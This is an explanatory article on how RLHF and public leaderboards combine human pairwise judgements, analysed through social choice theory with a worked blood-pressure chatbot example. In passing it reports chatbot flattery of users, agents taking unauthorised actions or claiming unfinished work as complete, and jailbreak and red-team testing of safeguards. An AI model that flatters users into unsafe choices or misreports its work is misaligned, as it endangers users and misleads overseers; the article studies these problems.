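# Combining the preferences of users, adversaries and experts to rank AI behaviour

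## Who judges AI behaviour, and what does a ranking of it mean?

Companies that build AI systems have to decide, for example, whether a chatbot should praise a weak essay, and whether it should answer a question about drug doses or send the person to a doctor. They cannot write a rule for every case, so they show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and combine thousands or millions of these judgements into a ranking. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) attribute this practice to the fact that people can recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can spell it out.

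Much of the theory comes from social choice, the mathematical study of how a group turns conflicting preferences into one decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists the questions a developer has to settle before collecting votes: which people to ask, what criteria they should apply, how to combine their answers, and how closely their stated judgements match their real preferences.

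A developer might ask users, experts or adversaries to judge AI behaviour. A user is an ordinary person with no tested competence in the subject. Paid crowd workers often stand in for users. An expert is a judge whose competence someone has checked through a licence, a test or a track record. An adversary is a judge whose interests conflict with those of the people the ranking should serve.

### One prompt, three answers

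Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I felt fine, so last month I stopped my blood pressure tablets and switched to garlic capsules. Smart move, right?" The chatbot could respond in at least three ways.

- **The flattering answer** congratulates the writer on taking charge of their health and agrees that the capsules are a good choice.
- **The frank answer** explains that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so feeling fine proves little. It adds that garlic capsules do not replace prescribed tablets, and urges the writer to measure their pressure and call their doctor.
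- **The refusal** states that the system cannot discuss medication and recommends a professional.

Each of these is a behaviour, meaning a way the system can respond in a given situation.

Only the user who asked a question can report whether the answer was clear, dealt with the question, or had a hurtful tone. But users' choices are an imperfect guide to their preferences. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* describes a smart pantry that infers someone prefers Doritos because they take them whenever they are available, when the person would rather eat better but keeps giving in. A user who picks a flattering answer may likewise be giving in to something they would rather resist.

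Users mostly cannot check facts. Arena, a company that runs public rankings of AI models, concedes that votes may miss errors because fact-checking is slow and laborious. When it audited more than two million claims from real conversations, it found only a weak positive correlation between a model's popularity and its accuracy. A long answer full of facts can win a vote despite containing mistakes, while a refusal tends to lose even though it contains no false claims. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in this kind of data, and expert labels among the remedies. The problem has affected real products, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

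A doctor can immediately see that the flattering answer is dangerous, but has no special insight into whether the frank answer's wording will keep a worried person reading. Being a doctor also doesn't give someone more right to decide how chatty an AI should be.

An adversary's preferences are useful because they can show a developer which answers to worry about. If the company selling the capsules could vote, it would rank the flattering answer first and the frank answer last. The money it would spend to get its way is a rough measure of what the flattery is worth to someone who profits from bad advice. Similarly, if a thief asks for help breaking into a bank account, a developer should worry most about the answers the thief likes best. Real adversaries seldom volunteer this information, so developers hire people to play the part. Before the wider launch of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI had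 expert organisations and trusted partners attack its safeguards. Such testers supply an adversary's point of view, but they are on the developer's side and don't have an adversary's motives.

### How comparisons change a model

A pairwise comparison is a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Other formats include scores, full rankings and written comments. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that good feedback should be natural to give, informative about what people value, and usable for training. Open-ended written comments are natural and informative, but they were not usable for training with the methods of 2024. Pairwise comparisons meet all three criteria tolerably well.

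In its usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into changed behaviour in four steps.

1. The developer collects two or more answers to each of many prompts, usually by sampling them from the model.
2. Judges pick the better answer in each pair. If several judges see the same pair, the developer may merge their votes, often by majority.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference between two scores.
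4. The developer adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

The last step matters more than it seems to. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the adjusted model produces each answer with a probability proportional to

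old probability × e^(β × score),

where β sets how hard the developer pushes. Take some invented numbers. Before training, the model gives the flattering answer 50% of the time, the frank answer 40% and the refusal 10%. The reward model has learned from people who enjoy praise, and its scores are 1, 0 and −1. With β = 1 the flattering answer rises to 76%, the frank answer falls to 22% and the refusal to 2%. With β = 3 flattery reaches 96% and the frank answer drops below 4%. The judges and their votes are identical in both cases. A modest lean among judges can become nearly uniform behaviour, which is why a small error in combining votes may not stay small.

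RLHF differs from standard voting theory, in which every voter ranks every candidate on a fixed list. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that in RLHF each judge sees a tiny sample of the possible answers, each answer reaches only a few judges, and the judges may not resemble the wider population. The reward model also has to score answers that nobody has voted on. So when it ranks the frank answer below the flattering one, it's possible that no human ever compared the two and that the model extrapolated the ranking from other people's votes on other prompts.

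Language models can also act as judges. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to compare responses. This is far cheaper than using human judges, and it shifts the question of whose preferences count to the people who choose the principles. Model judges also have their own biases. They prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do, according to Arena.

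### The same votes as a league table

Developers and customers also use comparisons to evaluate finished models. The best-known example is Arena, which began as a PhD research project at UC Berkeley and was called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, before taking its present name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the official ranking. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026).

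Anonymity removes one bias but not others. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two that remained in a stream of votes Arena began counting in May 2026. The model shown on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company that had supplied the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and subtracts them.

Training and evaluation can overlap. AI companies enter unreleased models on Arena under codenames, and the votes can influence which version goes forward. Arena has also used five million of its own votes to train an image model, FLUX.2-dev, which then rose to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. The rise shows that the model improved in the judgement of Arena's voters. It is weaker evidence of quality by any other standard, because Arena votes were used both to train the model and to rank it.

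### Ranking models and ranking behaviours

A league table ranks whole models by averaging over whatever prompts people happened to type, so a developer cannot use it to find out whether a frank answer should rank above a flattering one in the blood pressure case.

The order of models also depends heavily on what is being measured. On the text leaderboard of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 eighth. On the same day, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 first by a wide margin and Gemini 4 Carbon seventh. Part of the difference comes from the method. Arena (2026) ranks agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) by what happens in real working sessions, such as whether the user approved the result, complained, or had to correct the agent, rather than by pairwise votes.

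Some rankings come closer to measuring behaviour. Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, covers 27 models and 90,000 sessions and checks for unauthorised actions, false attribution, and work that an agent presents as complete when it isn't. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) is more detailed, testing 24 models on 37 behaviours across 904 scenarios. Models that scored well on one behaviour tended to score well on others, and a general alignment factor explained a substantial share of the variation. This gives some support to ranking models in a single table, because a model's overall position carries information about how it will behave, although it can't establish which behaviour is right.

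### What people want and what is true

Two people who vote differently may want different things, or one of them may be wrong. These cases call for different responses, but they can't be told apart from the votes alone.

Suppose 100 people compare an excited tone with a neutral one, and 60 prefer the excited tone. Nobody is mistaken, and the developer can use the 60–40 split to decide whether to follow the majority, offer a setting, or vary the tone. Asking experts to settle the conflict would be odd. Now suppose 100 people compare two answers about a drug dose, and 60 prefer the one that gives double the safe amount because it reads more confidently. This split reflects the voters' preferences and is not evidence about the drug. The developer needs a pharmacist to judge the answers, because more votes from the same crowd would only make the wrong dose look better supported, and a compromise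 between the two doses would make no sense.

Coyne (2026) uses both tone and medication dosage as examples in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, and argues that the distinction should shape the whole process. For factual questions, a developer should choose judges for their knowledge and can treat agreement between them as a sign of quality. For questions about a community's preferences, the judges should represent that community, and low agreement may accurately reflect its views. In Coyne's third model, judges merely stand in for the developer, so a judge who disagrees with the developer is wrong by definition. OpenAI's InstructGPT project of 2022 worked largely this way. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to screen out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

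Common practice often ignores the difference between questions of fact and questions of taste. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat conflicting votes as noisy estimates of one shared truth. That is reasonable for drug doses but misleading for tone, because the methods then treat a minority's taste as an error to be removed.

Real prompts rarely fall into a single category. A vote on the three blood pressure answers mixes at least three issues. Whether garlic capsules can replace the tablets is a question of fact. How bluntly to break the news is largely a matter of taste. Whether a chatbot should discuss medication at all is a question of policy, and people's views on it may concern what strangers receive as much as what they receive themselves. Even calling an answer "harmful" involves more than fact. A doctor can estimate the risk of stopping the tablets, but the estimate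 doesn't settle whether the patient should be free to take that risk.

Coyne's remedy is to split the judgement into parts and collect each part from people suited to judge it. Arena does something similar when it audits accuracy, checking a claim about the president's age but not a claim that the president is doing a good job. Coyne admits that somebody still has to decide how much weight to give accuracy and tone when they conflict. That decision is again a matter of fact, a matter of preference or a choice for the developer.

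### Adversaries and opposing camps

Political opponents are not adversaries in the sense used here, even when they vote against the majority. Opposing camps usually disagree, but there is no reason to presume that either is hostile to the people the ranking should serve, and each has a legitimate claim on the outcome. Their disagreement can also be useful. Community Notes, the system that attaches corrections to posts on X, selects notes that people from different ideological sides rate as helpful, so approval from a usual opponent counts for more than further approval from an ally.

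Applying that rule to the capsule seller would be a serious mistake. If the seller counted as a camp, the frank answer would need the approval of the one party that loses money when patients hear it. The opposite mistake is just as bad. A developer who treats a political camp as an adversary and discards its votes as attacks disenfranchises part of the public.

Ballots do not record voters' motives. A lonely patient who likes encouragement and a company that wants to sell capsules can both rank the flattering answer first, and their votes look the same in the count.

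## How do separate judgements become one ranking?

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one ranking or one choice. Two sensible rules can pick different winners from identical votes. Suppose 100 users each rank the three answers to the blood pressure question:

| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | flattering | frank | refusal |
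| 40 | frank | refusal | flattering |
| 9 | frank | flattering | refusal |

Each ranking contains three pairwise comparisons. Someone in the top row prefers the flattering answer to the frank one, the flattering answer to the refusal, and the frank answer to the refusal. The 300 comparisons add up to three contests:

- The flattering answer beats the frank answer by 51 to 49.
- The flattering answer beats the refusal by 60 to 40.
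- The frank answer beats the refusal by 100 to 0.

### The majority's choice and the points winner

A Condorcet winner is an answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote. Here, the flattering answer is the Condorcet winner because it beats both alternatives.

The Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, ranks answers by points. With three answers, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. The frank answer gets 149 points, the flattering answer 111 and the refusal 40, so the frank answer ranks first. Each total is also the number of comparisons that answer wins, because an answer earns one point on each ballot for every answer ranked below it.

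The two rules disagree because Borda counts the size of each victory. The flattering answer beats the frank one by only two votes, while the frank answer does far better against the refusal than the flattering one does. Nobody ranks the frank answer last, but 40 users rank the flattering answer last.

If those 40 users moved the flattering answer from third place to second, it would win the Borda count by 151 points to 149, even though none of them would have changed their mind about whether the frank answer is better than the flattering one. The frank answer's win under Borda therefore has nothing to do with its being medically correct.

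### What the Bradley–Terry model does with the votes

Developers who train a reward model seldom describe the process as a vote. They fit the Bradley–Terry model. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the predicted probability that y beats another answer z is

P(y beats z) = e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z)) = σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores predict an even contest, and a lead of 2 predicts that the leader wins 88% of the time.

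Training adjusts the scores to make a total penalty, the loss, as small as possible. For each comparison the loss is

log(1 + e^(−(winner's score − loser's score))).

A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the winner's score is 2 higher, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Training therefore raises winners' scores and lowers losers' scores until the effects of conflicting votes balance.

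Only differences between scores matter, so the refusal's score can stay at 0. The best fit to the 300 comparisons then gives the frank answer about 1.71 and the flattering answer about 1.12. The model's predictions do not match the votes:

| Contest | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Frank over flattering | 49% | 64% |
| Frank over refusal | 100% | 85% |
| Flattering over refusal | 60% | 75% |

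All three predictions are wrong, and the first has the wrong winner. But each answer's predicted shares add up to the same total as its actual shares, 149% for the frank answer and 111% for the flattering one.

### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

Bradley–Terry training produces a Borda ranking because these totals match. Halpern and colleagues prove this for an idealised case in which the developer knows the vote share for every pair of answers and can give each answer its own score. The proof has three steps.

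1. At the best fit, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged. For a given answer, the effect of such a change is proportional to its predicted wins minus its actual wins. Each answer's predicted wins must therefore equal its actual wins.
2. An answer's actual wins, added up over all opponents, are its Borda score.
3. An answer's predicted wins depend only on its own score and the fixed list of scores in the pool. If a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie, the same formula applies to every answer, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. The answer with more Borda points must therefore have the higher score.

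Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 published a method for calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. These early versions assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model. In 2009, Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda in close to its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell then proved it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

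The ordinary loss has no best fit when one answer wins every comparison, because raising that answer's score always lowers the loss. The proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues also covers this case. They add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single solution and keeps the Borda order.

Training on the fitted scores shifts the chatbot's answers in the order of the ranking. If the chatbot from the earlier example trains on these scores with β = 1, the frank answer rises from 40% to about 58%, the flattering answer falls from 50% to 40%, and the refusal falls from 10% to 3%. With β = 3, the frank answer reaches 82%. Direct preference optimisation follows the same order because, according to *Aggregation*, it raises the probability of answers in line with their Borda scores.

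### The pool of answers affects the winner

Borda measures how well an answer does against the other answers in the pool, so the result depends on what the developer puts there. Suppose the developer samples both answers in each comparison from the chatbot itself. The frank answer's average win rate minus the flattering answer's is then

0.40 × (share of refusals) − 0.01 × (share of all other answers).

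The frank answer leads only if refusals make up more than 1 in 41 (about 2.4%) of the sampled answers. If a developer had already taught the chatbot to refuse less often, refusals could fall below that level, and the flattering answer would then rank first even though users' preferences had not changed.

Real data collection is rarely even. *Aggregation* warns that developers may oversample long or controversial answers, and that different groups of judges may see different pairs. Real reward models also score every answer with the same network, so they cannot set each score independently. The Borda result is best read as describing what the training loss tends towards, and it does not guarantee the exact ranking a particular reward model will produce.

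The same issue affects public leaderboards. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that leaderboards such as Arena's use Bradley–Terry scores, under which a model can beat every rival head to head without coming first.

### Taking a majority vote first

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent alignment projects merge the votes on each pair into a single majority label before training.

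Keeping only the majority's choice for each pair reduces the 300 comparisons from the 100 ballots to three labels: flattering beats frank, flattering beats refusal, and frank beats refusal. A 51–49 result now counts the same as a 100–0 result. Bradley–Terry training still ranks answers by wins, but an answer now gets at most one win from each contest. This is Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The flattering answer has two wins, the frank answer one and the refusal none.

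The preprocessing step therefore changes the winner from the frank answer to the flattering one. It can remove judges' mistakes about facts, but when the question is a matter of taste, it discards the preferences of 49 people in the closest contest.

A developer can also end up with something like Copeland's rule by collecting only one vote per pair. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well despite violating many principles of voting theory, and show that it can respect majorities under certain conditions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) identifies the condition as having one evaluator per comparison. A single vote on a pair is the majority for that pair, and an answer that wins all its comparisons comes first.

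This guarantee applies to the votes the developer collected, which may not match the views of the population. Suppose a developer asks one randomly chosen user, out of the 100, about each pair. The frank answer wins both of its contests 49% of the time. The flattering answer, which is the population's Condorcet winner, wins both of its contests only 31% of the time, so it is less likely to come first. In the remaining 20% of cases, each answer wins once. If the developer pools many similar prompts, the reward model's training data will again contain conflicting votes, and its ranking will probably move back towards Borda's.

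### When judges apply different standards

The Borda result also applies when votes conflict because judges followed different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the standard they applied.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with a public dataset from Anthropic. In one half, judges chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained one scoring model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They recorded how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

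| Training votes | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with human choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise that neither group of judges had been asked to make. It kept most of the first model's ability to identify helpful answers, but it still ranked a harmful answer higher in a quarter of the tests.

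Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. A developer can then rank answers by the low end of the range, which penalises an answer that scores well by one standard and badly by another. In the better of their two versions, this greatly reduced the harmful choices, to 13.4%, while lowering agreement on helpfulness by two percentage points, to 66.2%. However, they tested only the scoring models and did not train a chatbot on the new scores.

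### Majority cycles

Majority voting sometimes produces no winner at all. Consider a different crowd of 100 users:

| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | flattering | frank | refusal |
| 25 | frank | refusal | flattering |
| 30 | refusal | flattering | frank |
| 15 | frank | flattering | refusal |

The flattering answer beats the frank answer by 60 to 40, the frank answer beats the refusal by 70 to 30, and the refusal beats the flattering answer by 55 to 45. Every user has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

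No set of scores can match a cycle, because the flattering answer would have to score higher than the frank one, the frank one higher than the refusal, and the refusal higher than the flattering answer. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no contests are tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when there is no cycle. Bradley–Terry training may not find those scores even when they exist. The first 100 ballots contain no cycle, but training still puts the frank answer above the majority's choice.

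Cycles become much more likely as the number of answers grows. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and when Liu and colleagues divided a population among those rankings at random, they found a cycle in about 6% of cases. They also modelled judges who each draw a ranking independently from the same distribution, with limits on how strongly that distribution can favour any answer. In this model, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as answers are added.

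A cycle among some answers need not affect first place, because another answer may beat all of them. But Liu and colleagues also prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. With three judges, the chance is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, so having four times as many answers roughly halves it.

These theorems matter for chatbots, which can produce an enormous number of answers to one prompt, but they are weaker evidence about choices between a few distinct behaviours. Real judges often share values or knowledge, so their rankings aren't independent. A cycle among hundreds of candidate answers may also consist of different wordings of the same advice, in which case a developer could safely ignore it.

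### Choosing at random among the answers in a cycle

One way to handle a cycle is to choose an answer at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no other choice, fixed or random, beats it on average in majority comparisons.

In the second crowd, the flattering answer beats the frank one by 20 points, the frank answer beats the refusal by 40, and the refusal beats the flattering answer by 10. In a three-way cycle like this, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins add up to 70, so the flattering answer gets a probability of 40/70 (4/7), the frank answer 10/70 (1/7) and the refusal 20/70 (2/7).

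To check the result, suppose a rival system always refuses. Against it, the lottery's average margin is

4/7 × (−10) + 1/7 × 40 + 2/7 × 0 = 0.

The margin is also zero against a rival that always flatters and against one that always gives the frank answer, so no mixture of the three can beat the lottery.

The probabilities are a poor guide to each answer's popularity. The frank answer gets a small share even though it has the most Borda points in this crowd (110, against 105 for the flattering answer and 85 for the refusal). It beats the refusal so heavily that a small share is enough to stop a rival from gaining by always refusing. A larger share would let a rival gain by always flattering.

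The maximal lottery always chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one. According to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), a lottery that is maximal for each of two judges remains maximal when their votes are combined. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only randomised voting rule that satisfies two particular consistency conditions.

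### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model chooses its answers at random, so it can carry out a lottery directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to do this without scoring each answer.

The developer first trains a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how likely people are to prefer one over the other. Because it compares answers directly, this model can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Two versions of the chatbot then compete, each trained to produce answers that people would prefer to the other's. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither version can do better by changing its strategy. At that point, the chatbot wins at least half the time on average against any rival.

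For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. In practice, developers keep RLHF's penalty for drift, so the equilibrium only approximates the maximal lottery.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They asked for a favourite colour and generated 2,048 comparisons from imaginary voters. Two-fifths preferred red, then green, then blue, and the rest preferred blue, then red, then green. Blue was the majority's choice, but red had the most Borda points.

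Standard RLHF trained the model to answer red almost every time, while a self-play method related to Nash learning trained it to answer blue. When the researchers removed green from the list, RLHF switched to blue. They then gave both methods a perfectly balanced cycle. Self-play produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF arbitrarily settled on green.

The results match the theory closely, but the setting was about as simple as possible, with one prompt, three one-word answers and voters who never made mistakes. The experiment confirms that the choice of rule can decide what a model does, but it doesn't measure how often the rules would disagree in ordinary chatbot training. Liu and colleagues show that fully optimised RLHF and Nash learning choose the same answer if the Bradley–Terry model describes the voters correctly.

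### What each rule favours

The three rules give these results for the two crowds:

| Rule | First crowd | Second crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, or Bradley–Terry on all votes | frank | frank |
| Copeland, or Bradley–Terry on majority labels | flattering | three-way tie |
| Maximal lottery, or idealised Nash learning | always flattering | 4/7 flattering, 1/7 frank, 2/7 refusal |

Borda favours broadly acceptable answers, so it suits a developer who wants one default answer that few people will strongly dislike. Halpern and colleagues report the usual complaint that it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that averaging can dilute a style that a large group strongly wants and remove rare but important preferences.

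Copeland's rule favours answers with majority support and ignores the size of each victory. That makes its results easy to explain to voters, but it cannot rank the answers in a three-way cycle.

Maximal lotteries also follow the majority when there is a clear winner, and otherwise produce a mixture that reflects the disagreement. Under standard assumptions, they have the lowest possible distortion, which is the worst-case loss of average benefit. Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. In the first crowd, 49 users prefer the frank answer to the flattering one, yet the chatbot would never give it. Random mixing is fairly harmless when it varies a chatbot's tone, but two patients who ask the same question about their tablets should not get opposite advice by chance.

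Another weakness of majority-based rules is that a few votes can change the result of a close contest. If two of the 51 users who prefer flattery put the frank answer first instead, the frank answer would win by 51 to 49. Copeland's winner would change, and the maximal lottery would switch from always choosing the flattering answer to always choosing the frank one. But the frank answer's Borda total would rise only from 149 to 151. A different sample of 100 users could easily produce a change of that size. Khalaf and colleagues have developed lotteries that are more robust to shifts in the mix of voters.

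## What can a ranking rule not guarantee?

On the first 100 ballots, the frank answer leads the Borda count only because the refusal is on the list, even though nobody ranked the refusal first. If the developer removes the refusal and recounts the same ballots, the flattering answer beats the frank answer by 51 points to 49, although no user has changed their mind about either.

Majority contests avoid this problem, because the flattering answer beats the frank one whether or not the refusal is on the list. But in the second crowd the majorities formed a cycle, so they gave no ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule has some problem of this kind.

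### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a group has to rank three or more answers and wants a rule with four properties:

1. The rule turns any combination of individual rankings into one ranking of all the answers, without cycles.
2. If everyone prefers one answer to another, so does the group's ranking (unanimity).
3. The group's order of two answers depends only on how each person orders those two (independence).
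4. Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preference between any two answers always prevails.

Arrow proved that no rule has all four. Independence forces a rule to settle each pair separately, and settling the second crowd's pairs by majority gives the cycle. A developer might instead require a two-thirds majority and call anything closer a tie. The frank answer then still beats the refusal, with 70 votes, while the flattering answer ties with both. No ranking fits these results either, because an answer tied with the frank one would have to rank above the refusal, and the flattering answer only ties with it. By Arrow's theorem, any other test for pairs that respects unanimity also fails to produce a ranking for some set of ballots, unless it leaves every decision to one person.

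So each rule in the previous section gives something up. Borda, Bradley–Terry training and Copeland's rule all violate independence. Copeland's rule produces a three-way tie in the second crowd, but ranks flattering above frank if the refusal is removed. A maximal lottery returns probabilities instead of a ranking. A developer who ignored the votes and fixed an order in advance would satisfy independence but violate unanimity.

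*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF. Dai and Fleisig caution that RLHF differs from an election in ways that affect how such results carry over. Still, the theorem already assumes a complete ranking from every voter, which is far more than a developer ever collects, so gathering more votes of the same kind can't get around it.

It is less clear that a ranking should satisfy independence. One argument for Borda is that 40 users ranked even the refusal above the flattering answer, which suggests that they strongly dislike flattery. A rule that satisfies independence cannot use that evidence. But the evidence is rather poor, because its effect depends on which other answers the developer happened to include.

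*Aggregation* covers one way around Arrow's theorem, which relies on people having single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the answers can be placed on a line so that everyone has a favourite point and likes answers less the further they lie from it in either direction. Majority contests then always give a ranking, and they satisfy Arrow's other conditions. The first crowd fits the line flattering–frank–refusal, because nobody ranks the middle answer last. In the second crowd each answer comes last on somebody's ballot, so no line works. Single-peaked preferences only make the majority's ranking consistent, and in the first crowd that ranking puts the flattering answer first.

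Mishra also applies a theorem by Amartya Sen about personal rights. Suppose Ann and Ben use the same chatbot, and it could swear with Ann only, with Ben only, or with nobody. Ann dislikes swearing but would rather hear it herself than have Ben hear it, so she ranks the options nobody, Ann, Ben. Ben thinks swearing would do Ann good, and ranks them Ann, Ben, nobody. If each has the right to decide about their own conversations, the rule must rank "nobody" above "Ann only", because Ann prefers it, and "Ben only" above "nobody", because Ben prefers it. "Ben only" then ranks above "Ann only", although both of them prefer the reverse. Sen proved that no rule can accept all combinations of preferences, follow every unanimous preference, and give even two people a right of this kind.

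### Near-duplicate answers

Adding a reworded version of an answer can change the winner, just as removing an answer can. In the second crowd, the frank answer has the most Borda points. Suppose the developer adds a second version that gives the same advice in slightly different words, and users split 50–50 between the two versions.

| Answer | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Frank, first version | 110 | 160 |
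| Frank, second version | – | 160 |
| Flattering | 105 | 165 |
| Refusal | 85 | 115 |

The flattering answer now comes first because its 60 to 40 win over the frank answer is counted twice. Adding a second version of the flattering answer instead would also put that answer first, by 155 points to 150.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this sensitivity among the flaws that reward models inherit from Borda. It matters more for chatbots than for elections. As Halpern and colleagues explain, a language model tends to produce the same few substantive answers in many wordings, and the number of wordings depends as much on how the developer sampled and filtered them as on what people want. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

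Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, make the requirement precise. When a new answer joins the pool very close to an existing one, the two should get nearly equal scores, and the scores of the answers already there should barely move. They prove that standard training fails this test and propose a weighted version that passes it:

1. Place every answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together.
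2. Give each answer a weight equal to the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer.
3. Multiply each comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of both answers.

Two near-copies share the weight that one answer would have had. If the three behaviours in the second crowd each take up a third of the space, each frank version gets a weight of one sixth. The frank versions then have a weighted average win rate of 53.3% and the flattering answer 51.7%, the same as before the copy was added. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies also changed the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

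The remedy depends on the developer's measure of similarity. Two answers that recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug are almost identical in wording but very different in value. The proof assumes that people's preferences change gradually between neighbouring points in the space, and a space built on wording would break that assumption. The measure could also make the opposite error and treat a friendly and a formal version of the same advice as distant. Maximal lotteries handle exact copies correctly without such a measure, but Halpern and colleagues note that even an almost exact copy can change the lottery.

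### How a unanimous preference can lose

If every judge prefers one answer to another, it seems any sensible procedure should rank the preferred answer higher. Bradley–Terry training does so when each answer can have its own score. But real reward models calculate scores from features, which are numbers that describe an answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the training can then fail to rank the preferred answer higher.

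In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) studied a linear reward model, which multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. They give a small example of what goes wrong, with one judge, three answers and two features. In the version below, the features are detail and warmth, and the judge gives them weights of 0.5 and 1. The squares of the reward model's weights must add up to 1, which keeps the weights small.

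| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Judge's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Warm | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The judge prefers the warm answer to the plain one, but the model learns to rank the plain one higher. The detailed answer differs greatly from the other two, so two of the three comparisons reward the model for putting weight on detail. The warm and plain answers are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss. Training therefore puts nearly all the available weight on detail, about 0.998 against 0.055 for warmth.

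Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement among judges limits the weights even if the developer doesn't, because a large weight that fits one judge's votes incurs a heavy penalty on the votes of a judge who disagrees. The comparisons that are most common, or that involve the biggest differences in features, then determine the weights. The model can therefore rank two answers against a unanimous preference if the answers are nearly alike.

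The proof by Ge and colleagues covers a broad family of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss. They also show that any linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes violate unanimity, so switching to majority labels doesn't help. They offer a variant of Copeland's rule that imposes unanimity as a condition and also respects the majority ranking wherever a linear model can express it. But this rule searches among rankings instead of minimising a loss, so a developer couldn't simply add it to ordinary training.

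Hollender and Kraiczy looked for a way to fix this while keeping the ordinary training method. More flexible reward models weren't enough, because unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width. Better data was more promising. A linear reward model satisfies unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers equally and all the differences are the same size. Its ranking may still contradict the majority, but they don't necessarily regard this as a fault. A ranking that always followed the majority would switch completely from one group's preferences to another's once the second group had more than 50% of the votes, and a developer might prefer something in between.

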